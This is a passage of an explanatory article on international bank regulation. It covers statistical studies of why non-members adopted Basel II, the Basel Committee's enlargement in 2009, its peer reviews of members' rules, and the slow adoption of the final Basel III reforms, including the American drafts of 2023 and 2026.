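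The history of the Core Principles fits this description fairly well. The G7 leaders called for better regulation in emerging economies, a committee of rich countries led the drafting, and the IMF and the World Bank, in which those countries hold a large share of the votes, assessed the results. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board went further and adopted measures for use against non-members that ignored certain standards, beginning with those on cooperation and information exchange. It could name such countries publicly, and its members could impose stricter requirements on financial firms operating there. Jones nevertheless thought low-income countries were unlikely to be blacklisted.

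Jones and Zeitz reply that there is little evidence of one state directly pressing another to adopt financial standards, except for the rules against money laundering. They consider pressure through the IMF more plausible, at least for Basel I. It explains Basel II poorly, since the IMF encouraged some countries to adopt it and discouraged others. Neither the committee's members nor the international organisations ran a concerted campaign to spread Basel II and III to other countries, but many non-members adopted parts of them anyway.

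However, a lack of recorded threats does not settle the matter, because regulators who fear exclusion may adopt a standard before anyone threatens them. Taiwan's regulators adopted Basel I because they feared that foreign governments would exclude their banks. Drezner could count Taiwan's decision as great-power influence, while Jones and Zeitz would attribute it to the links that banks create between regulators.

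## Statistical tests of why non-members adopted

Most single cases, including Taiwan's adoption of Basel I, fit more than one theory, so Jones and Zeitz (2019) compared many countries at once in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*. They tested whether a non-member adopted more of Basel II when countries tied to it through banks, supervisors or investors had already adopted more.

Jones and Zeitz gave each non-member a score from 0 to 10 for the number of Basel II components it had adopted. Most of the data came from the Financial Stability Institute's surveys of 2012 to 2015. According to the Global Economic Governance Programme, which published the dataset, the surveys asked authorities when they had first introduced each rule. This let Jones and Zeitz calculate scores back to 2004. They also collected scores for the committee's members, since a non-member may copy members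 as well as other non-members.

### How the test works

A spatial lag is the average score of the countries with which a given country has ties. In 2008, for example, Nigerian banks had subsidiaries in Cameroon, Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Britain. With made-up scores of 1, 0, 2, 2 and 10 for those countries, Nigeria's spatial lag would be 15 ÷ 5 = 3. In symbols:

Lᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ

Lᵢ is country i's spatial lag, yⱼ is the score of another country j, and wᵢⱼ is country j's weight in the average. Countries without a tie to country i have a weight of zero. The others have equal weights that add up to 1.

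Jones and Zeitz used this average because they wanted to measure how far a country's partners had gone in adopting the components, regardless of how many partners it had. Without averaging, a country tied to five others that had each adopted two components would have a lag of 10, the same as a country tied to just one that had adopted all ten. Averaging gives the first country a lag of 2 and leaves the second at 10. Jones and Zeitz calculated a separate lag for each of four kinds of tie.

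| Kind of tie | Two countries have a tie if | Example from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming banks | A bank from the other country operates in this one | Morocco with France and the United States |
| Banks abroad | One of this country's banks operates in the other | Nigeria with Ghana and Britain |
| Supervisors' networks | Both belong to at least one of 12 networks | Thailand with 18 countries |
| Competition for capital | Both governments have the same credit rating | Namibia with Brazil, Croatia, India and Peru |

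A fifth lag, for important trading partners, served as a placebo. If regulators seemed to copy their countries' trading partners just as much, the apparent influence would probably come from general openness to the world economy rather than from banking.

Jones and Zeitz then estimated this equation:

yᵢₜ = α + ρLᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βXᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is country i's score in year t, and α is a constant. Lᵢ,ₜ₋₁ contains the country's five spatial lags from a year earlier, and ρ contains their coefficients. Each coefficient in ρ is the difference in a country's score associated with an average of one more component among its partners. Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ contains other characteristics of the country from a year earlier, and β contains their coefficients. These characteristics include bank lending relative to the economy, corruption, democracy, central bank independence, region, and whether the country had an IMF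 agreement in the previous three years. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the part of the score the equation doesn't explain.

### The results for 2008

Jones and Zeitz mainly compare 96 non-members in 2008, the last year before the committee expanded. Two of the five lags were statistically significant in the full model, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such strong associations. Each additional component adopted by the countries hosting a non-member's banks was associated with 0.572 more components at home, and each additional component adopted by fellow members of its supervisors' networks was associated with 1.085 more.

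Suppose two non-members are alike except that one has banks in countries that average 6 components and the other in countries that average 4. The equation predicts that the first will have adopted about 1.1 more components (2 × 0.572). That is a large difference, because non-members had adopted only about two components on average in 2008. One more component might mean having rules for operational risk as well as credit risk.

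A difference of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in average adoption went with about 0.93 more components for networks and 0.73 more for banks abroad. The gap between the coefficients is larger, with the network coefficient almost twice the one for banks abroad, because average adoption varied less among networks than among host countries (standard deviations of 0.856 and 1.282).

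Jones and Zeitz found a significant coefficient for incoming banks when they tested them alone, but not when they added the other ties. Competition for capital and trade had no significant effect in the full model either. The trade result supports the view that regulators were responding to something specific to banking.

Of the country pairs in which a non-member's banks operated abroad in 2007, only 10% had a committee member as the host. Most ties were between two non-members, like Nigeria's with Ghana, so the result for banks abroad is weaker evidence about licences in New York or London than it may appear. Jones and Zeitz also had no data on where banks hoped to expand, so they could not test whether regulators adopted Basel II to win new licences for their banks. They suggest instead that a shared standard made it easier for home and host supervisors to work together.

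### The smaller sample of 2013

Jones and Zeitz repeated the analysis for 2013 with 65 countries. Only competition for capital was significant in the full model. When countries with the same credit rating had adopted three more components, a country tended to have adopted 0.834 more itself, or about 0.28 for each component. The coefficients for domestic banks operating abroad and for supervisors' networks were no longer significant, and the coefficient for foreign banks operating in the country was close to significant.

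The two samples differ partly because of the enlargement. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea were among the non-members in 2008 but had seats by 2013. Jones and Zeitz also dropped European Union countries, which they treated as represented through the EU. The countries that left the sample had relatively high scores, and some had large international banks. The remaining countries had adopted less on average, although their partners, many of them now members, had adopted more.

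Jones and Zeitz conclude that, for smaller economies, competition for investment matters more than their banks' operations abroad. This fits the interviews in poorer countries. But the financial crisis also came between the two dates, so the change of countries may not explain the whole difference.

The smaller sample also makes the insignificant results hard to interpret. The full model estimates the effects of five lags, seven other characteristics and the regions from only 65 countries. Most of the lags were significant when Jones and Zeitz tested them one at a time. The same countries often share banks, networks and credit ratings, so 65 countries may be too few to separate the effects of these ties. A lag's loss of significance in the full model therefore does not show that regulators weren't influencing each other.

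### Influence or similarity

Each of the two samples is a snapshot. Jones and Zeitz did not follow countries through time to see whether a regulator acted after its partners did. Measuring the partners' adoption a year earlier helps only a little, because a country that adopted a rule in 2005 would normally still have it in 2007 and 2008.

Influence can also run both ways. If Ghana's supervisors copy Nigeria's while Nigeria's copy Ghana's, each country's score partly results from the other's, and an ordinary regression may overstate how much either influences the other. Jones and Zeitz checked their results with generalised spatial two-stage least squares, an estimator designed to allow for this. It requires the countries whose adoption it explains to be the same as those that may influence them, so they ran it for both years, once including members in both roles and once excluding them entirely.

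Supervisors' networks were significant in all four of these models, even for 2013, and competition for capital was significant in three. But the effect of banks abroad disappeared, and the trade placebo, which should not be significant, became so when the sample included members.

Jones and Zeitz have an explanation for both results. Members had committed themselves to Basel II, so their ties are weak evidence of why they adopted it, and members that trade with each other will have similar scores anyway. Leaving members out removes non-members' ties to the countries that had adopted the most. This second point is more convincing for 2013, when members were the hosts in about 25% of the country pairs formed by non-members' banks, than for 2008, when they were the hosts in about 10%. The effect of banks abroad in 2008 could still depend on that small group of hosts, because their scores were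 so high, but the finding would then depend on fewer ties than the sample of 96 countries suggests.

The network result was more robust, but countries in the same network often already share a region, a language or a kind of banking. They may adopt the same rules because they have similar banks, hire the same advisers or send staff to the same courses. Controlling for region accounts for some of these similarities, but not for those within a region or between French-speaking countries on different continents.

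Another reason for caution is that the network coefficient, 1.085, probably overstates the influence of colleagues. If every regulator in a closed network adopted 1.085 more components for each one its colleagues added, each round of copying would be larger than the last, until all of them had adopted everything. Non-members' adoption of Basel II instead levelled off at an average of under four components. The estimate may include the effect of circumstances that the countries share.

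Testing for competition for capital has a similar problem. Countries with the same credit rating may compete for investors, but they are also likely to have similar incomes and institutions. Namibia and Peru could have made similar choices in 2008 without either paying attention to the other.

*The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas* (2014) makes more use of timing, but studies a different reform: the choice of which public bodies supervise a country's financial institutions. It uses event history analysis, which estimates what makes a country more likely to change its policy at a given time. The paper links banking crises and certain peer groups to convergence on heavily promoted ideas. This makes it more plausible that regulators follow their peers, though a decision about who supervises banks may spread differently from a capital rule.

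The scores also measure only adoption, so a country that adopts rules without enforcing them, known as mock compliance, gets the same score as one that enforces them all. The Angola chapter in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones 2020), a book of eleven case studies, is subtitled "the politics of mock compliance". Counting simple and difficult rules equally seems to matter less, because the results hardly changed when Jones and Zeitz gave the harder components more weight.

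### Differences between the adopting countries

In their 2017 paper, Jones and Zeitz looked mainly for explanations within each country. They had Basel II scores for 115 non-members in 2008, but many poorer countries lacked other data, so they tested one or two factors at a time, always controlling for financial depth (credit to the private sector as a percentage of GDP). The samples for Basel II ranged from 36 to 98 countries.

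Financial depth was the most reliable predictor. Countries with financial depth one standard deviation higher, or about 39% of GDP, had adopted roughly two more components of Basel II. A one-standard-deviation difference in regulatory quality, a World Bank index of how well a government makes and applies rules, went with one more component. Countries with at least one bank abroad had adopted 1.15 more components than countries with none, but this result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce an association that strong about one time in ten if there were no real link.

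That result is weak because the study tested sixteen factors besides financial depth, and one or two of them could be expected to pass the 10% test by chance. The link with banks abroad is more credible because it also appeared for Basel III in 2015, at the stricter 5% level, when a bank abroad was associated with 0.76 more components.

The two papers agree on some factors and disagree on others.

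| Factor | Jones and Zeitz (2017), Basel II in 2008 | Jones and Zeitz (2019), Basel II in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial depth, one standard deviation | About 2 more components | 0.63 more |
| Own banks abroad | 1.15 more if there is at least one | 0.572 more for each component among host countries |
| Foreign banks at home | No significant effect | No significant effect in the full model |
| A few banks holding most assets | More adoption | More adoption |
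| Corruption | No significant effect | Less adoption |

The large fall in the estimate for financial depth suggests that the estimates from the earlier regressions included the effects of other factors. Countries with deep financial systems also tend to have capable regulators and international banks, and a regression that tests one factor at a time cannot separate their effects. The samples also differed, which may help explain the disagreement over corruption.

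Both papers, and the interviews in the eleven countries, give little support to the idea that foreign banks bring the standards with them. But the two papers draw on the same surveys and use the same count of components, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

In the 2017 regressions, a banking sector's existing capital ratio did not predict adoption, which suggests that the cost of raising capital was rarely the obstacle. A recent banking crisis did not predict adoption either, although *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas* links crises to changes in who supervises banks. A crisis may give a government a reason to reorganise its supervisors but no reason to want more complicated capital rules.

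### The IMF and Basel I

While the two papers by Jones and Zeitz cover Basel II and III, *Market Forces or International Institutions?*, by the political scientist Meredith Wilf (2017), covers Basel I. Jones and Zeitz cite it as evidence that a country's engagement with the IMF helps explain whether it adopted Basel I. In the subtitle, Wilf calls the role of the international financial institutions "under-emphasized".

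Bryce Quillin argues that the 1988 accord spread without enforcement or a systematic political effort to encourage adoption. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as such an effort. IMF staff can have a large effect by recommending Basel I to one borrower after another, even if no government organises a campaign. But a link between the IMF and adoption may not show that the IMF caused it, because countries often turn to the IMF in a crisis, when they may have their own reasons to reform their banks. IMF influence also cannot explain why Taiwan adopted Basel I, since Taiwan was not a member of the fund.

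Wilf's finding is compatible with the results for Basel II, because the IMF's advice on Basel II varied from country to country. Jones and Zeitz did not expect IMF agreements to predict adoption consistently. They controlled for whether a country had an agreement, but that variable does not measure what the IMF advised. If the IMF persuaded one borrower to adopt Basel II and another to wait, the two effects could cancel out in the average, even though the advice was decisive in both countries.

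The case studies suggest that the IMF's influence varied in this way. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Key findings* concludes that the IMF and the World Bank put less direct pressure on poorer countries over Basel II and III than earlier accounts assumed, with important exceptions. West Africa was probably one of them.

In Pakistan, the main influence on adoption changed with each standard. Natalya Naqvi's chapter *Pakistan* attributes the adoption of Basel I to the World Bank and the IMF. Politicians who wanted to expand financial services then promoted Basel II, and bank regulators later promoted it too. By the time of Basel III, Pakistani banks had expanded abroad and were calling for the new rules.

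## The enlargement of 2009

At the start of 2009 the Basel Committee had members from thirteen countries. Twelve had belonged since its first meeting 34 years earlier, and Spain was the only addition. By mid-June the committee had invited fourteen more countries and territories, including China, India and Brazil.

Outsiders had asked for more say long before 2009. In November 2000, experts from eleven emerging economies formed a group to offer an alternative to the views of the G7 and the committee. In a 2001 report, they criticised how little voice emerging countries had in the main institutions, but the report had little effect. During the Basel II talks, a group of Asian and Pacific central banks raised the idea of a rival committee. Walter (2019), in *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting*, gives Andrew Crockett, who ran the BIS until 2003, some of the credit for preventing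 this "Asian Basel". The Basel Committee often defended its small membership by arguing that countries whose firms dominated world finance deserved a privileged place in regulating it.

### The crisis and the G20 summit

That argument became much harder to make after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which began at banks in the committee's own member countries. The BIS concedes that banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little liquidity, under rules the committee had written.

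In 2008 the G20 consisted of nineteen large economies and the European Union. Its finance ministers and central bankers had been meeting for about ten years, but its leaders met for the first time on 15 November 2008, in Washington. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (White House, 2008) blamed the crisis partly on regulators and supervisors "in some advanced countries" who had not dealt with the growing risks. It said that the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had created in 1999 to coordinate financial regulation, "must expand urgently" to include more emerging economies. It said only that the other standard-setting bodies, which included the Basel Committee, "should promptly review their membership".

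The rich countries also needed help. *Changing Global Financial Governance* (Chey, 2016) argues that emerging economies had grown so much that nobody could manage the crisis without their cooperation. Part of the help needed was money. *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance* (Helleiner, 2016) reports that the IMF's lending had shrunk to about $10 billion before the crisis, and that in April 2009 the G20 leaders agreed to add $500 billion to its funds. China, the world's largest creditor, held most of its foreign assets in dollars. Selling them quickly would have made the crisis worse, but China would have suffered losses, so it had a strong reason to keep them.

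The committee sent its first invitations about three weeks before the April summit. The timing suggests an exchange of seats for support but does not prove one. Offering a country a seat certainly required less commitment than lending it emergency funds. The Federal Reserve agreed to supply dollars to the central banks of South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and Singapore during the crisis, but Helleiner reports that it considered India, South Africa and Indonesia unworthy of the same help. All seven countries had places on the Basel Committee by June.

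### Two rounds of invitations

| Announced | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2009 | Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia, South Korea | 20 |
| 10 June 2009 | Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, Hong Kong, Singapore | 27 |
| September 2014 | European Union | 28 |

The Basel Committee (2009) chose the first seven countries at its meeting of 10 and 11 March. Its chairman, Nout Wellink of the Dutch central bank, presented the decision as a response to the G20 leaders. The Financial Stability Forum (2009) had announced its own enlargement a day earlier, inviting all eleven G20 countries that were not yet members. The Basel Committee invited only six of those eleven in March, along with Australia. In June the Basel Committee (2009) invited the other five and gave no reason for the delay.

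The June notice described these five simply as the G20 countries not yet on the committee. The committee's secretary general later said in American Banker's *Basel III Point Man Answers Critics of the Capital Rules*, "We thought it made sense to align our membership with the G-20." Hong Kong and Singapore did not belong to the G20, but both were large financial centres. Under its 2013 charter, the committee considers how important a country's banks are to international financial stability when it admits new members.

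That test alone would probably not have selected all fourteen. In 2018, by Walter's figures, credit to businesses and households was 205% of GDP in China but only 23% in Argentina. Argentina's G20 membership explains its seat better than the size of its banking system does.

Some new members took the invitation as a compliment to their supervision. The head of APRA, Australia's bank regulator, said it acknowledged others' high regard for the country's regulatory system. ANBA's *Brazil becomes a member of the Basel Committee* reports that Brazil's central bank also credited the quality of its own supervision, but added that the invitation came from a G20 proposal. Neither of the committee's notices mentions a test of compliance, and the committee did not set up its programme for reviewing members' rules until 2012.

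The Basel Committee made smaller changes in 2014. It admitted a second Indonesian authority and the European Central Bank's new supervisory arm, the Single Supervisory Mechanism. It also gave observer status to Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (Basel Committee, 2014).

The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, because many countries send both a central bank and a separate supervisor. The United States sends four institutions. The Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 23 institutions from the thirteen older member countries, 20 from the jurisdictions that joined in 2009 and two from the European Union. The Russian central bank is still on the list, although the BIS has suspended its access to BIS meetings.

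### Countries without a seat

South Africa is the only African country with a seat. Most countries that had adopted Basel I, including richer ones such as Norway and New Zealand, remained outside.

The committee involves non-member countries mainly through the Basel Consultative Group, where their senior supervisors discuss new proposals at an early stage. The group includes authorities from 48 countries, 16 of which already have seats on the committee. The other 32 range from Austria and Denmark to Rwanda, Tajikistan and Vietnam. Regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank also take part. An official of the South African central bank and a representative of supervisors from international finance centres co-chair the group.

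Members of the group can comment on a draft but do not take part in the committee's decision. Some officials told Walter that communication with non-members through the regional consultative groups was too "one-way", with the committee mostly informing the others of its work. *Mind the Gap* (Jones, Beck and Knaack, 2018) asked for the Basel Consultative Group to include poorer countries and for the committee to involve the group more when designing standards. The group now includes poorer countries, so the second request matters more.

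A task force of the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, proposed giving some countries outside the G20 rotating temporary seats, like those on the United Nations Security Council. Some officials from large emerging members supported this when Walter asked them, but most preferred to keep the permanent membership as it was and increase their own influence within it. Countries that had been outsiders until 2009 now had reasons to keep the group small, because they valued its prestige and close contact with experienced supervisors.

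### What the new members asked for and obtained

The new members arrived just in time for the main negotiations over Basel III. The committee settled the overall design in July 2010, thirteen months after the second round of invitations. According to Chey, some scholars expected the new members to make agreement harder, because emerging economies wanted different rules. Others thought that little had changed and that the rich countries, above all the United States, still led. Chey objects that the first group assumed emerging economies could write their own proposals and get them adopted, while the second studied mainly the leading powers.

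Agreement did not become noticeably harder after the committee grew. Basel II took almost six years to prepare, but a committee twice the size agreed on the first part of Basel III about two years after Lehman Brothers failed. The urgency of the crisis probably helped. Walter finds that the committee also published more standards per year after 2009 than before, and that the sharpest conflicts over Basel III were between the United States and Europe.

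The new members got some of what they wanted. Between 2009 and 2011 they warned that proposed risk weights would make trade finance, the credit that pays for imports and exports, scarcer and more expensive. European members and development banks shared this concern, and the committee's decision largely satisfied them.

They also helped to keep the zero risk weight that many countries allow for their own government's debt in local currency, which the committee considered ending after the crisis. If it had chosen a weight of 20%, a bank holding 1,000 in such bonds would have needed 16 of capital against them (1,000 × 20% × 8%) instead of none, and government borrowing could have become more expensive. Several rich members also opposed the change, and in December 2017 the committee acknowledged that it had no consensus.

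In both cases the new members had allies among the old ones. Because the committee works by consensus, a group of members can block a proposal fairly easily, but drafting a new rule and winning support for it takes far more expertise. Emerging members did worse when they had fewer allies. India argued that higher capital ratios would slow growth in emerging economies, but the committee raised them anyway. In 2019 officials from emerging members were still asking for longer deadlines than those for rich countries.

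Duvvuri Subbarao, who headed India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, said the rich countries would agree on a deal before a meeting and then present it for approval. "Emerging markets have a vote but not a voice", he said. His predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, made a similar complaint about North American and European dominance. Subbarao is the better witness because he was governor throughout the main Basel III talks, while Reddy left office before India joined.

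Both men spoke after leaving office. Serving officials complained less, but this does not mean they were satisfied. A regulator who cites Basel to resist political pressure at home would weaken that argument by calling the standards a product of rich countries.

Many members from emerging economies also lacked the specialists to argue over technical drafts, and their banks had less expertise to offer them. Regulators from one country told Walter that they could not take full part in some working groups because they lacked detailed enough data on individual banks. A delegate who objects to a proposed risk weight needs such data to show how it would affect actual loans, so delegates without it have reason to stay quiet.

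Walter argues that emerging members took part in large part to listen. Their supervisors could learn from more experienced colleagues and get early warning of regulatory changes in the United States and Europe that might affect their own economies. Indonesian officials valued even discussions that went well beyond their country's current needs. This helps explain why no emerging member left, although the officials Walter interviewed also had a personal interest in meetings that gave them status and contacts.

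### Signs of growing influence

China's position has changed the most. According to Walter, it largely copied international standards until the early 2000s, moved its own rules closer to them between 2004 and 2015, and has since adapted them more freely. Other participants told Walter that Chinese influence had grown since 2009, though it had not reached the level of the United States or the main European members. China may also have won a small victory in a related body, the Financial Stability Board, which dropped the term "shadow banking" from the title of its yearly report on lenders outside the banking system. In 2017 Zhou Xiaochuan, the governor of China's central bank, still thought the country had "a long way to go" before it played a more significant part in writing rules.

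A deputy governor of India's central bank also said in 2017 that others were slowly beginning to hear emerging economies' views. Leadership posts offer some firmer evidence. Every chairman of the committee from 1974 to 2024 came from one of the thirteen older member countries, but officials from Mexico, Hong Kong and South Africa now hold three of the eight posts leading its four permanent groups. The Hong Kong official and a British colleague co-lead the group that develops the standards.

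Even so, *The Future of Global Financial Regulation* (Jones and Knaack, 2018) concludes that global standards tend to follow the priorities of advanced economies.

### Why the committee opened its membership

One explanation for the enlargement is that the Committee admitted countries that had already adopted its rules. According to Walter, all the new members had applied Basel standards for some years before they joined. India had adopted Basel I in 1992 and begun applying Basel II in 2007. Chinese regulators had often translated Basel texts directly into national rules. In the trade press, *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee* also noted in March 2009 that the new members were using Basel II.

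But this cannot explain why the enlargement happened in 2009. Basel I had already spread widely by the late 1990s, but for another decade the committee offered no emerging economy a seat. It then invited seven countries within four months of the G20 leaders' call.

The other explanation, that the crisis had weakened the committee's authority, fits the timing much better, and it also fits what officials said. Mario Draghi, who chaired the Financial Stability Forum, said it had to involve the leading emerging economies "to be effective and retain legitimacy" (Reuters, *Türkiye to join Financial Stability Forum*, 2009). Wellink told Investment Executive that the Basel Committee's enlargement would help the "global reach and acceptance of our standards". The standards already had global reach, so acceptance was probably the greater worry.

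The founders' record made this worry reasonable. Lall's *From Failure to Failure* describes Basel II as a standard that regulators abandoned before fully applying it. India had adopted it before 2009, but the United States, which had helped write it, had not.

Still, the crisis did more damage to the founders' claim to decide alone than to demand for their rules. Walter finds no serious attempt by emerging economies to set up a rival committee, though they later set up rival funds for emergency lending. Such a committee would have had less expertise to share, and foreign investors might have trusted its rules less. The new members instead joined the existing committee. They already used its standards, and most had neither the staff nor the allies to rewrite them.

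## Peer review among members and departures from their own rules

Members of the Basel Committee promise in its charter to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks. The promise has no legal force, and for decades the committee had no regular way to check whether members kept it. In January 2012, according to the BIS, the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee endorsed the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Under it, members report which standards they have adopted, and officials from other countries grade how closely the resulting rules match the Basel text.

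### How the reviews work

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current procedure. A review takes about a year and begins with the country assessing itself. The committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a committee member or an official of similar rank. The secretariat picks experts from other authorities, who may include non-members. A review of the rules on risk-weighted assets typically has six experts. Two of them check each part of the national rules and list every place where it looks weaker than the Basel standard.

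The team then estimates how much each gap matters. Suppose a bank has capital of 80 and, under the Basel text, risk-weighted assets of 1,000, so its ratio is 8%. If its country's rules leave out 100 of those assets, the bank reports 80 ÷ 900, or 8.9%, without raising any capital. The team makes such calculations for a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the relevant assets, and relies on judgement where it has no figures. It also considers whether a harmless gap could become important within three years.

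| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Each component of the rules gets a grade, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. The country under review can improve its grade by amending its rules before a cut-off date about three months before publication. It can comment on the draft report but takes no part in the committee's decision to approve it. The committee then publishes the report with the grades, the country's reply and a list of the amendments made during the review.

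The handbook sets no penalty, and a country with a poor grade has to report back to the secretariat only if it changes its rules.

The reviewers also do not check whether banks follow the rules or whether supervisors enforce them. A country that let its banks hide losses by renewing bad loans could therefore earn the top grade, as long as its published rules matched the Basel text. The IMF and the World Bank assess supervision separately.

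### The grades for the capital rules

The Basel Committee finished its first round of capital reviews in December 2016. Its *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020) lists 15 members as compliant, three as largely compliant and nine as materially non-compliant. The nine were the committee's members from the European Union, which then included Britain, and they received a single grade because the same law applied to all of them.

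| Grade | The 13 older members | The 14 members that joined in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Canada, Japan, Switzerland | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey |
| Largely compliant | United States | Indonesia, South Korea |
| Materially non-compliant | Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | None |

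The newer members did better in the peer reviews. South Africa's rules, for example, were compliant in all 14 components, according to Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D322*. The gap is smaller if the EU is counted once, but even then three of the five older jurisdictions got the top grade, compared with 12 of the 14 newer ones.

Later reviews show the same pattern. By March 2020 the committee had reviewed ten jurisdictions' rules on stable funding and on large exposures, which limit how much a bank can lose if a single borrower fails, and had found all ten compliant with both standards. Nine of the ten, all but Canada, had joined in 2009, according to the dates in the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Risk & Compliance reported that the United States was only largely compliant with the same standards in 2023. Britain, the last member reviewed in that round, was also only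 largely compliant, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

A likely reason is that the reviewers compare texts, which favours countries such as China that had often translated Basel's wording directly. By contrast, the European Parliament and EU governments rewrite the text as law, and the US Congress had forbidden regulators to rely on credit ratings, which Basel's rules used. Newer members may also have wanted good grades more, because foreign investors and supervisors knew less about their banks. The results do not suggest that the reviewers were lenient with the most powerful members.

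### What members fixed and what they kept

Reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations in members' capital rules, and members corrected most of them before the reviews ended. Members also corrected the vast majority of the 200 or more deviations in their rules on the liquidity coverage ratio. The number of changes made during the reviews, when members faced a deadline for improving their grades, is good evidence that the reviews prompted them, though some might have come anyway.

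Counting deviations gives a badly worded definition the same weight as an exemption that saves banks billions, such as the EU's exemption for certain derivative contracts. When a company that owes a bank money on a derivative contract becomes less creditworthy, the contract loses value even if the company never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against such losses, known as credit valuation adjustments. The EU exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments because lawmakers feared that banks would charge these customers more for protection against swings in interest rates and currencies.

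In 2014 the reviewers graded this part of the EU's rules non-compliant, the lowest grade, but the EU still kept the exemption when it revised its capital rules ten years later. Published grades seem to get governments to make minor corrections to their rules, but not to give up something that banks and their customers value.

Banks can also dispute the grading method. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2025) complained that the United States might get a poor grade for having stricter rules than its peers. American regulators were expected to stop the results of banks' own models from falling below 100% of the standard figure, compared with Basel's minimum of 72.5%, yet reviewers might still mark the country down for technical differences.

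When the committee revised its handbook six months later, it told reviewers to consider substance over form but kept the principle that strict rules in one area cannot make up for weak rules in another. The bankers have a point, since a bank absorbs losses with its total capital. But if members could offset one rule against another, each could claim that its own mix of rules was strong enough, and the grades would become much harder to compare.

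### The slow adoption of the 2017 reforms

Members agreed to apply the final part of Basel III from January 2022, but postponed this to January 2023 during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Basel Committee reports that by 30 September 2026, three quarters of members had published all the rules, but only 47% had put them all into effect. The figures exclude Russia, which has not reported its progress since 2021.

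| Part of the final reforms | Members with the rules in effect, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the limit on savings from banks' own models | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustments | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, meaning losses on securities and other assets that banks trade | More than 40% |

The market risk rules account for much of the delay. Only one more member brought them into effect in the year to September 2026. The committee expects the reforms to be nearly complete in the first half of 2027, because almost all members have announced dates no later than April.

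### The American drafts of 2023 and 2026

American regulators published their first draft in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise required capital by 16% for the banks it covered. In a comment to the Federal Reserve, Zaring (2026), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this with increases of 10% for European banks and 3% for British ones. The draft went beyond Basel in several places. For example, it set higher risk weights on home mortgages than the European and British rules, and it lowered the weight on loans to sound companies only if the companies' shares or bonds were publicly traded. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said at the time that the draft "exceeds what is required by the Basel agreement".

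Banks campaigned against the draft, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve put forward a milder version. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that it would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by an estimated 9%. The regulators never completed that version either.

On 19 March 2026, regulators under leadership appointed by President Trump proposed new rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the new version of the Basel reforms would by itself raise required capital by 1.6% for the largest banks. But three related changes would more than cancel this out, so these banks' requirement would fall by about 6% overall. (The Congressional Research Service gives 9% as the effect of the 2023 draft, which conflicts with the regulators' original estimate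 of 16%.)

One of the three changes would ease the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Another would cut the average capital surcharge on the eight globally important American banks from 2.7% to 2.3%. Regulators had already completed the third, to the leverage ratio, in late 2025. It changed the minimum capital for these banks' parent companies from 5% of total exposures to 3% plus half of a surcharge based on their global importance. With a 2% surcharge, the requirement is 4%, so a bank with exposures of 1,000 needs 40 of capital instead of 50.

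That is a large cut, but Basel III uses essentially the same formula for globally important banks. Some American rules had been stricter than the international minimum, so the regulators could lower their banks' capital requirements while moving closer to the Basel text.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who led its bank supervision when it issued the 2023 draft, dissented from the new proposal. He cited two examples of what he considered material departures from Basel III. The first was the lack of a floor under the results of banks' own models. Zaring answers that the proposal relies almost entirely on standard methods, and that Basel allows a country to leave out the models. This is a good answer, because without the models a floor has little to limit.

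Barr's second example was securitisations, which are securities backed by packages of loans. Basel reserves a favourable setting in its formula for simple and transparent securitisations, but the American proposal would apply it to securitisations in general. Zaring replies that the proposal has other safeguards and that the EU is also planning lower requirements for some securitisations. This reply is weaker, because a similar plan in Europe does not bring the American rule into line with Basel, and reviewers could still count the rule as a deviation under the handbook.

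The United States has still not adopted final rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date as 10 December. Even after a vote, the rules may not take effect soon. The March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, which makes it hard for their risk managers to obtain money and staff for the work (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

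### Why Europe and Britain waited

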